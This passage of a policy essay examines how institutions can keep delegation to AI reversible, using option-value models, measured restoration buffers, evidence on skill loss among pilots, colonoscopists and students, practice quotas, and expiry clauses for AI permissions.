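An irreversible step can still be the right one. For example, the ministry should close the manual process if keeping it ready would cost 13 instead of 3. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes option value as a shadow tax on the irreversible choice, which makes that choice less attractive without ruling it out.

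The 21 depends on an assumption that slow harm breaks. It assumes that when the system goes wrong, the ministry finds out while it can still go back. Let d be the probability that it does. With probability 1 − d it carries on and takes the full loss of 40, so the reversible choice is worth:

*7 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 × (1 − d) = 9 + 12d*

If d is 1, this gives 21 again. If d is 0, it gives 9, which is worse than the 12 from closing the manual process, because keeping that process ready subtracts 3 and the ministry never uses it. The two choices are equal at d = 0.25. Fisher makes the general point that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The benefits office learned nothing for years, and a ministry that kept a manual process ready but waited for complaints before switching could easily have a d below 0.25.

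So reversibility protects against unseen harm only if a test is run on a set date, whether or not anybody is worried. The test need not be very good. In the earlier example, ten years of noisy annual tests had about a 45% chance of exposing the decline. At d = 0.45, the reversible choice is worth 14.4 before the cost of testing.

False alarms reduce the value of keeping the choice reversible. Suppose the tests cost 1 in total and detect a bad outcome 60% of the time, but also wrongly fail a good system 10% of the time, so that the ministry gives up the gain of 20. The reversible choice is then worth 9 + 7.2 − 1.4 − 1 = 13.8, still more than the 12 from closing the manual process. If the tests wrongly failed a good system 25% of the time, the reversible choice would be worth 11.7, and the ministry would do better to close the manual process. A second test before abandoning the system would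 probably be worth the cost.

The probability d also combines the chance that the ministry notices the harm with the chance that its return to manual work then succeeds. If each chance is 0.5 and the two are independent, d is 0.25 and the ministry has gained nothing by paying for reversibility. Checking the system's decisions improves only the first chance, and practicing the return improves only the second. An expiry date on the permission sets a deadline for doing both.

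### When learning favors going ahead

In the valley, people can learn more without building anything, for example by paying for biological research. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. But sometimes people can learn only by doing, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. This kind of information strengthens the case for some development, and how much depends on how quickly it arrives.

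Delegation involves both kinds. A ministry can measure an AI system's accuracy on old claims before delegating new ones, but it can't find out what ten years of delegation do to caseworkers without delegating. A pilot in one office would be like an exploratory well. It is a good idea, but a one-year pilot would mostly show the benefits, because the harm takes longer to appear and a pilot office can borrow experienced people from offices that still work by hand.

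Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that the prospect of learning more can also weaken the case for holding back. That prospect always favors flexibility in all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to close the manual process, but it may not in choices of degree. In one of Epstein's models, a person divides wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and learns something about the return on savings before the second decision. Saving is the flexible choice because money already spent can't be recovered.

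The prospect of better information gives this person a reason to save more, because extra savings can be put to better use once the news arrives. It also gives them a reason to spend more now, because better decisions later make the future less worrying. The result depends on relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much people dislike gambling with a given share of their wealth. The person saves more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and the two effects cancel if it is exactly 1.

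Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the real exceptions are narrow and probably don't matter much in practice. For instance, they show that another of Epstein's apparent exceptions, about how much capital a firm buys, disappears under a better definition of flexibility. Their argument concerns models of investment, and it is uncertain how far it applies to delegation. A ministry deciding what share of claims to hand over could easily behave like the saver who spends more, delegating faster this year because it expects next year's test to catch any trouble. This risk is a reason to keep a delegation limit even where testing is good.

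### Measuring the way back

Option value explains why it is worth paying to keep delegation reversible, but a ministry also needs to know whether it can still reverse it. The ministry can check this by calculating the reversibility buffer, which is the tolerable time minus the restoration time, in hours or weeks.

Suppose the benefits office also runs a desk that makes emergency payments to people who have no money for food. These people can manage for 72 hours if the payments stop. When the desk first automates, its staff can go back to paying people by hand within 24 hours, so the buffer is 48 hours. Each year some staff leave and the others forget a little of the manual process, so the time needed to restore it grows by 15%.

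| Years since automation | Hours to restore manual work | Buffer (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 48 |
| 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 4 | 42 | 30 |
| 6 | 56 | 16 |
| 7 | 64 | 8 |
| 8 | 73 | −1 |

The buffer runs out after about eight years. In all that time the system may never have failed, and every payment may have gone out on time. The general formula is:

*years until the buffer is gone = ln(tolerable time / restoration time) / ln(1 + yearly growth)*

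With these numbers it gives ln(3) / ln(1.15), or 7.9 years. Halving the starting restoration time to 12 hours would add only about five years, while halving the growth rate to 7.5% would add more than seven. An office that can afford only one of these changes should probably choose to slow the growth, which mostly means keeping people in practice.

The tolerable time can shrink too. If people come to count on being paid the same day, they keep less in reserve, and an outage hurts them sooner. If the tolerable time fell from 72 hours by 5% a year while restoration time grew by 15% a year, the buffer would last less than six years.

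A growing workload has a similar effect. Collingridge described how energy planners built capacity for the demand they forecast, and consumers then adjusted to the larger supply, making the forecast come true. An office whose system can handle any number of claims may take on other offices' work until it can no longer afford enough staff to process a day's claims by hand.

The office has to hold a drill to learn its restoration time. It would switch the system off on a day the staff don't know in advance and time how long they take to reach a normal day's volume at the usual accuracy. Service is restored only when both are back to normal, so a desk that gets one payment out after 20 hours has not restored it. To avoid delaying people's payments, the office could instead leave the automated payments running in the background and have the staff work on copies.

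Drills also provide the measurements a tripwire needs. If the rule required the desk to retrain people whenever the buffer fell below 24 hours, an annual drill would trigger it in the fifth year, almost three years before the buffer was gone. An office that waited for a real outage might not measure its buffer until the ninth year.

The tolerable time is harder to establish, and the office is a poor judge of it because a generous estimate saves it money. Claimants, or a body representing them, should help set it. A large buffer also doesn't show that the system is deciding claims well. An office that could return to manual work in a day could still wrongly refuse people for ten years because it had no signal that it should switch back.

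### Two attempts to define the point of no return

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) defines a "reversibility threshold" as the point past which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by normal means. Beyond it, rebuilding would cost so much for so long that a sensible institution would keep paying for AI instead. The threshold depends on the growth of AI's abilities, how much an institution has delegated and where in the institution the losses fall.

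That idea describes the benefits office well. The office could hire and train new staff in the tenth year, but each year's budget would give it a reason not to.

Sahoo's estimate of when institutions reach the threshold is much weaker. In the model, capacity shrinks each year at central rates of 8% for delegation and 9% for disuse. Institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years at those rates, 8 to 12 at faster ones and 40 to 50 at slower ones. But the paper gives no value for the threshold, and the date depends heavily on it. At the central rates, an institution that delegated everything from the start would lose 17% of its remaining capacity a year. It would reach a threshold of half its original capacity in about four years and a threshold of one tenth in about twelve.

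The equation also has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, even when it is well above the threshold. Any decay will therefore eventually take capacity below any chosen threshold, so a threshold would appear at every decay rate tested, which is Sahoo's reason for calling its existence a robust finding. The decay rates are also doubtful. Some of the studies behind them report skill losses of 10–20% a month, which would compound to 72–93% a year, and Sahoo uses 9% as a cautious figure.

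The paper's historical evidence is that US federal spending on prevention, as Sahoo classifies it, fell 39% between 2007 and 2024 and did not recover with the economy. But spending is a poor measure of whether an agency could take back work it had delegated, and Congress may have had other reasons to cut it.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, start from the decisions instead of the people. They argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI system will always be right, so safety should rest on keeping irreversible power out of its hands. They set three boundaries:

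- AI has no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure.
- AI has no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons, computing clusters or capital accounts.
- AI's authority to expand its own powers grows no faster than a small fixed rate, unless an outside body approves.

Low error rates can be misleading. If each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 actions will do so. A person who merely approves whatever the machine proposes is not in control.

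However, the boundaries don't fully protect against slow harm, because they sort decisions one at a time. An appeal can reverse almost any single decision in the benefits office, but nobody can easily reverse the combined effect of ten years of decisions, which no individual decision on the list captures. Shu and Wei describe how firms cut staff and let exception procedures deteriorate around a successful system, but their boundaries don't forbid this.

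Shu and Wei present a theorem that the three boundaries together keep the most powerful decision maker human. But the proof treats the third boundary, a limit on the rate of growth, as though it were a ceiling. Like a yearly limit on new delegation, a limit on the rate still lets the total keep growing. A cap on AI's total authority would fix this.

Shu and Wei say that their framework needs case studies to find the point at which human oversight stops mattering. Neither paper measures how long any real institution took, or would take, to get a task back from a machine. A drill at one benefits office would be a modest contribution by comparison, but it would measure that time for one institution.

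### Tolerances and exit plans in finance

Financial regulators already require something close to the buffer. Under British rules, firms must identify their important business services, such as letting customers make payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption that customers and markets could bear. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026), firms had until the end of March 2025 to finish the mapping and testing needed to stay within those tolerances. New Law Journal's *Stress-testing the City* (2026) explains that firms must plan for "severe but plausible" events, and that their boards must approve a self-assessment that the firm reviews at least once a year.

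An impact tolerance corresponds to the buffer's tolerable time. Staying within it, as required, means keeping the buffer above zero, and this is checked in the annual review.

Pinsent Masons' *FCA's operational resilience findings necessitate action on contracts* (2026) calls the FCA's verdict after the first year broadly positive. But the FCA based its review on the firms' own assessments, which is weaker evidence than watching them cope with an outage. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, was less satisfied with firms' testing. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CEO letters on 2026 priorities for supervising UK deposit takers* reports that the PRA expects firms to improve their testing and wants boards to consider routinely how new products, IT upgrades and outsourcing affect resilience. The same habit would help the benefits office, whose managers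 never asked in the ten years how each new step changed their ability to go back.

The FCA has also warned firms against relying on narrow, time-based tolerances, according to New Law Journal. At the payments desk, for example, staff could meet a limit set only in hours by restoring manual work within 72 hours for just a tenth of the people waiting.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit plan for technology services that support a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave its supplier without interrupting its business or harming its service to clients. The plan must identify alternatives, which can be another supplier or running the service itself, and the firm must document the plan, test it and review it periodically.

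These rules are the best working models available, but they protect the service and only incidentally preserve people's ability to run it. A bank can satisfy DORA by planning to move from one AI supplier to another. That plan helps if a supplier goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but not if both suppliers' systems make the same mistake or the bank discovers that it no longer understands its own lending decisions. New Law Journal reports that the FCA has warned against complacency about suppliers that seem replaceable, and that warning applies even more when every replacement is another AI system. For delegation to AI, a regulator would also need to require at least one tested exit plan that returns the work to people.

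The rules also deal with interruptions, which everybody notices. An AI system that slowly got worse while running without interruption would stay within its impact tolerance.

### How the Netherlands went back to paper

The Netherlands took voting back from machines nationwide. By 2006, nearly all Dutch voters used electronic voting machines, most of them made by Nedap. Amsterdam, one of the last big cities to switch, did so that year.

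A small campaign group whose name means "We do not trust voting computers" got hold of Nedap voting machines. In October 2006 it showed on television that someone with brief access could replace the chips holding the software and so change the count. The group also picked up radio signals from the machine that could reveal a vote. The accented letter in the Christian Democrats' full name changed the signal from the display, so a person outside the booth could tell when a voter had chosen that party. At the time, nobody had shown that the machines had altered a national result.

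The government had the intelligence service test the machines for such signals. A model made by another company, Sdu, did badly, and the government withdrew approval for it at the end of October. Some 35 municipalities, including Amsterdam, then had about three weeks to arrange another way to vote in the parliamentary election on November 22. Amsterdam used paper ballots and red pencils.

In September 2007 a government commission found that the approval process had paid too little attention to security. It proposed machines that would print a paper ballot for each voter, and scanners to count the ballots. In May 2008 the government decided that developing these would cost too much for what they added, and the whole country went back to voting with pencil and paper.

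Several things made this possible. Electoral law still contained the rules for paper ballots, with machines as a permitted alternative, so Parliament did not have to invent a procedure. A poll worker can learn in an evening how to hand out and count ballots, and a city can recruit more poll workers if it needs to. Elections also come months or years apart, which gave most municipalities far longer to prepare than Amsterdam's three weeks. Little else depended on the machines. Parties still submitted lists of candidates, and officials still added up the results from each polling station, whichever way people voted.

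Restoration took little time compared with the buffer, however long the machines had been in use. The benefits office is in nearly the opposite position, because its task takes more than a year to learn and its claimants can wait only six weeks. The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that a country can reverse a nearly complete delegation, but only for work that people don't easily lose the ability to do.

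The Dutch return to paper ballots is stronger evidence for testing. The voting machines had passed the official approval process, and voters had no way to see their weaknesses. Outsiders found the weaknesses because they looked for them without waiting for a disputed election. Paper ballots took longer to count and required more staff, and in 2013 another commission recommended electronic help with printing and counting them. Dutch voters were still marking ballots with red pencils in the parliamentary election of October 2025.

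## Keeping people able to take over

Unlike counting ballots, deciding disability claims takes a skill that people can lose. That skill is probably the hardest part of a manual fallback to maintain, because manuals and paper forms can be stored, but people lose practice every day the AI system does the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated factories and cockpits. Engineers often regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

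Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong. An operator who monitors an automated plant has had less practice than someone who runs one by hand every day. After years of monitoring, an expert may be close to a beginner again. Classroom teaching doesn't solve this, because people build this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and recall it more easily the more often they use it.

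Bainbridge also reported a worry that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. The benefits office reaches that next generation of staff around its fifth year.

People also find it hard to monitor a machine. After about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the company bought the machine because it makes better decisions than people do, the person watching has no good way to tell when a decision is wrong.

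Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so trainers should also teach general ways of working out what is wrong. Budget offices will find this hard to accept, but the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures.

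Much of this was reasoning from a small number of early studies. Later researchers have tested parts of it, with mixed results.

### What airline pilots forgot

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew on autopilot, then by hand with a flight director, which shows what control movements to make, and then by hand with the automation off, using only the basic instruments. Only two said they ever practiced flying without the automation.

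The pilots' ability to handle the aircraft was mostly intact. During arrivals they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 2% of cases on autopilot and 10% in each manual condition, a difference that could have been due to chance. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they did worse with partial automation than with almost none, missing 38% of assigned speeds with the flight director on and 6% with it off.

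The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. Maintaining a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work," Casner told Inside Science. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons and work out what came next, which they had all learned in training but no longer practiced. They missed assigned altitudes in five of 32 cases, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. They also had trouble recognizing failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

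Similarly, in a 1971 experiment, pilots who had not flown for four months could still handle the controls but had forgotten many of the procedures. US rules allow for this difference. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years can still fly by sight without passengers, but flying on instruments requires practice within the past six months.

The pilots' minds wandered from the flight about 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Supervising the automation closely may preserve some skill, but the less attentive pilots may also have been weaker to begin with. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

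Nearly all of a caseworker's skill is mental, the kind that faded. Deciding a claim means remembering rules, weighing medical evidence and noticing what is missing from a file. If the pattern carries over, the benefits office should expect its caseworkers' skills to fade faster than a pilot's handling of the controls.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

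Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

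The doctors may have come to rely on the marks, but the study was observational and other things changed too. Poland suspended a screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers that a serious gap and suspects that differences between the patients also affected the result. Zhou adds that these doctors' overall detection rate was 25.7%, below the US target of 35%.

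Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either they had become less attentive whether or not the AI was on, or something other than lost skill was lowering detection. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters was 29.7% before the doctors used AI and 30.0% after they had stopped. Less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while using AI, but kept no clear gain afterward.

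For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The interval narrowly excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish estimate is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89, and the two studies measured different outcomes. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

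Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The drop among the Polish doctors could therefore be a habit of attention that wears off once the AI is gone. This matters for a fallback because an institution can recover from a bad habit much faster than it can train new people.

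*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese center that had installed AI in half of its examination units. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But doctors would normally get better with three years of experience, which could hide some loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for experienced colonoscopists, and the Norwegian result makes a large permanent loss less likely. But all of these doctors had learned to find growths without AI, and none of the studies followed doctors who had trained with it from the start.

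### Learning with an assistant

The experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students addresses that gap more directly. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two versions of an AI tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give students the answer. Students who used this version got 48% higher grades during practice, but many relied on it too heavily, and the group scored about 17% lower in exams after losing access to it.

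The other version drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. It raised practice grades by 127%. Its users then scored about the same in the exam as students who had only a textbook and notes, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

The hints avoided the harm, but the huge improvement during practice led to no visible gain in the exam. Someone who saw only the students' assisted work would have badly misjudged all of them. A benefits office that assesses new caseworkers on decisions they made with AI has the same problem. It could train them with an assistant that asks what a medical report implies before giving its own view, and then test them without it.

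The experiment covered a few practice sessions in one subject, so it can't show what years of such use would do. It is still stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study.

### A model of practice and forgetting

How much practice is enough? Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to answer this with a model in which skill and delegation affect each other. Skill changes over time according to this equation:

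*dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD*

- H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
- D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI.
- α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting.
- ε is a small allowance, normally 0.01, for relearning from almost nothing, for example through training.

The first part of the equation is learning, which is fastest when people do much of the work themselves, already have some skill to build on and still have room to improve. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. In a second equation, delegation rises when the AI system's ability, K, exceeds human skill, and rises faster when other people delegate too. Delegation therefore reduces skill, which makes further delegation more attractive.

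Suppose a manager fixes the share of delegated work instead of letting it drift. Skill settles where learning and forgetting balance. Leaving out the tiny ε, that gives:

*long-run skill = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)*

If people learn four times as fast as they forget, doing half of the work by hand keeps their skill at 0.75. Skill falls to about 0.63 if they do 40% by hand, 0.42 at 30%, and zero at 20%. In general, people must do more than β/(α + β) of the work themselves to keep any skill, where α is the rate of learning and β is the rate of forgetting.

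No single practice quota can therefore suit every job. Park and colleagues estimated the two speeds from 15 countries' mathematics scores between 2003 and 2022. With their central values, the minimum quota is about 24% of the work, but uncertainty in the learning speed alone gives a range of about 10% to 33%. They also used each country's internet use as a proxy for delegation, which is a rough measure.

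Park and colleagues tested practice rules in a simulation of 100 people, with random variation and occasional AI failures. With AI ability set at 0.9, skill ended up as follows:

| Tasks people must do without AI | Long-run skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Practice on 20% of tasks nearly doubles long-run skill, which Park and colleagues present as a favorable trade-off. But the simulated people start with a skill level of about 0.8 and still lose more than 60% of it under this rule. Only the 40% rule keeps skill above 0.5. An office that adopted the 20% rule might believe it had protected its manual fallback when it had mostly slowed the loss of skill.

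In the simulation, skill also settled at a higher level when the AI failed more often, at 0.346 with the AI unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Scheduled practice avoids this loss of trust.

The most dramatic result is a drop in long-run skill from 0.594 to 0.162 as AI ability rises from 0.85 to 0.90. Park and colleagues say that this threshold comes from the structure of their model and that nobody has observed it. To place real systems on the ability scale, they divided AI models' scores on four professional tests by human experts' scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Those figures are out of date because such tests are now largely too easy for current models, and test scores don't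 measure how much work people hand over to AI.

The evidence behind the forgetting speeds is thin. For colonoscopy, the model is fitted to a single data point, the Polish drop, and a curve with one adjustable number will always fit one point. If Park and colleagues had used the Norwegian trial, the forgetting speed would have come out near zero. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on some tasks as a 38% loss of skill, but a pilot can fail a task after forgetting only one step.

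The paper also overstates how long recovery takes. It claims that people with no skill left would need about 2,000 time units without AI to get halfway back, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries. The 2,000 figure assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the start. In the paper's equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, and solving it with the same values gives about 92 units. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8.

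The model is still useful for comparing rules, and an office could check one of its predictions. If practice below some minimum achieves almost nothing, a token hour a month may waste money.

### Duties to stay in practice

Aviation has the longest experience with such rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued safety alerts in 2013 and 2017 encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. These alerts are only advice, although Park and colleagues describe them as effectively a mandatory practice policy. Since 2019, however, training rules have required US airlines to include departures and arrivals flown by hand in pilots' simulator training.

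The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the Act would cover a benefits office in Europe that used AI for these decisions.

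These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses on the list and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Oversight of this kind concerns the decision in front of the overseer. The Act does not expressly require anyone to practice the task without AI, or require the organization to keep enough people to do it. An office could meet the competence requirement in its first year with experienced caseworkers. By its eighth year, its officers might be certified to oversee the system but have never decided a claim themselves. A regulator could fix this by reading "competence" as the ability to decide a sample of claims unaided, which would give the office a reason to provide practice.

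Hospitals prepare for a more basic failure, the loss of their electronic records. US government guidance advises them to keep enough paper forms on each ward for at least eight hours of care, train staff to use them, and hold an unannounced drill at least once a year. The forms replace only the record system, so they still rely on the judgment of the nurse who fills them in. If doctors came to depend on AI for diagnosis, paper forms would not help them diagnose patients without it.

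### Taking over in a real outage

On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three electricity distributors in Ukraine. Operators watched their cursors move as the attackers opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that let control rooms send commands to substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers again from their desks.

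The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They then ran parts of the network manually for months while they repaired the control systems. This was possible because the equipment still had manual switches and the companies had enough crews who knew how to use them to reach the substations. A more heavily automated network might have lacked any of these. The crews also knew at once that they had to act, whereas people facing a slow harm would not.

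Hospitals have needed their paper procedures for much longer than eight hours. On May 20, 2025, a ransomware attack hit Kettering Health, a hospital network in Ohio. The network canceled planned procedures, and staff kept records on paper until the core of the electronic system came back on June 2, almost two weeks later. Emergency care continued, but the network had much less capacity for everything else.

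Airports had a similar experience that September, when ransomware disabled check-in software that several of them shared. Staff in Brussels knew how to check passengers in by hand and did so, but they were far too slow for a normal day's traffic, and the airport asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the following Monday's 276 departures. Heathrow, which used the same software, kept most of its flights running.

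None of these outages involved AI making the decisions, so they are evidence about fallback in general. They suggest that a fallback usually restores only part of a service, and that an institution should decide beforehand which part. The benefits office could rank claims from people with no other income first. It would then need far fewer practiced caseworkers than if it had to process every claim by hand.

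### The price of practice

Park and colleagues estimate that working without AI for a day reduces that day's productivity by about 20%. That estimate is too low wherever AI makes a large difference. If a caseworker decides claims three times as fast with AI, working without it cuts a day's output by two thirds, and doing so one day a week cuts the week's output by 13%.

Requiring people to decide a fifth of all claims by hand takes up more than a fifth of their time. Say a claim takes an hour by hand and 20 minutes with AI. For every 100 claims, the 20 done by hand take 20 hours and the other 80 take about 27. The manual claims then take up 43% of staff time, and the office needs 40% more staff time than if it used AI for every claim. Both percentages rise as AI improves, so pressure to drop the rule will grow as people need the practice more.

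The office could keep some staff skilled with less manual work by concentrating practice among them. In the simulation, if everyone does 20% of tasks by hand, skill settles at about 0.3. If half of the staff did 40% by hand and the other half none, the first group would settle at about 0.53, assuming the groups did not influence each other. The total amount of manual work would be similar, but the first group would be much better able to train the others. However, half of the staff would then supervise decisions they couldn't make themselves. Rotating people between the groups every year or two might help if they relearn quickly.

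Delegation also frees time, and people may use it to learn something more valuable. A caseworker who no longer summarizes medical files could spend more time talking to claimants and become good at it. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. When AI took over one and people put all the time they saved into the other, total skill rose slightly above its starting level. When AI was good at both, people's skill at both declined.

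The second result depends on the model's assumption that people delegate whatever AI does well, but people also keep up skills for other reasons, and many still play chess. A bigger problem with using the argument about freed time against fallback is that it concerns how much skill people have in total. In an outage, the office needs one particular skill, deciding claims, and caseworkers who have instead become excellent at talking to claimants don't have it.

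### When the human backup is worse

In some tasks, AI alone already does better than people, including people who are using it. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of diagnosis in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. Requiring a doctor to make the decision would have meant more wrong answers. The trial used written cases rather than patients, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

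Practicing without AI on real patients then harms some of them. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A hospital that turned the AI off for a fifth of its screening so that radiologists could practice might miss about 28 more cancers in every 100,000 women screened.

A higher detection rate is not always a better result. In the Japanese colonoscopy study, doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, pointed to these figures and suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. The study did not randomize patients, so the differences could reflect who was in each group, but they are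 still a reason to check what an AI system is better at before concluding that people are the weaker backup.

Where AI outperforms radiologists, they can practice on old images whose outcomes are known. This harms nobody and gives them the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential. Caseworkers could practice on closed claims that went to appeal. On live cases, the AI system can give a second opinion after the person has decided.

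Human backups can be worth keeping even if they perform worse than the AI system. When the system is down, patients would otherwise get no diagnosis, so a doctor who is right 74% of the time is still useful. This supports keeping enough people to cover urgent work, but it doesn't require them to approve every decision while the system is working. The case is weaker where a second, independent AI system could take over, though the two systems may share a fault, and someone has to be able to recognize it.

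Some tasks are too fast or too complex for people to take over, however much they practice. Bainbridge argued that industrial plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and advised against building a plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

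## Authority that expires unless renewed

Keeping caseworkers in practice lets the benefits office stop using its AI system, but it doesn't make anyone decide whether to stop. A sunset clause does, because the office has to stop using the system if nobody renews its permission by the expiry date. An open-ended permission would let the office carry on without anyone making that decision.

An expiry clause also determines which side loses when the evidence is weak, as it usually is with slow harm. Suppose five years of tests suggest that caseworkers' skill is falling by 1% a year, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points either way. The true change could be anywhere from a 1% rise to a 3% fall. Under an open-ended permission, a critic has to prove that skill is falling and can't, so the system stays in use. If the permission instead expires unless the office shows that skill is falling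 by less than 2% a year, the same data are not enough to renew it, and the office has to stop using the system.

A law that restricts AI can also expire, which restores the authority it limited. In 2020, California began a three-year ban on police running facial recognition on body-camera footage. The legislature didn't renew the ban, so police regained the option in January 2023 without anyone voting for it. Someone worried about slow harm would want expiry dates on permissions to use AI, but not on restrictions.

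### Agency reviews in Texas

Texas has set expiry dates for state agencies since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), each agency first assesses itself, and the commission's staff then research it independently and publish a report. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend. The agency closes, with up to a year to wind down, unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years.

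The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews so far. The state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, or 7% of the number of reviews, and abolished another 54 while moving or merging their work. Agencies that survive often have to change, because the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001.

In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire after reviewers found that it had often been passive in critical functions. Legislators moved the lottery to the state's licensing department. They could end the agency because another one could do its work.

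Texas reviewers must now ask whether an agency uses AI, how it oversees the AI, and how the AI affects its mission. They don't have to ask whether the agency could still work without AI. Twelve years is also a long time to wait for a review. A benefits office on that schedule would have had its first review two years after the court asked about back injuries.

### A surveillance law that lapsed

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, every renewal set a new date, and Congress has generally changed the law when renewing it.

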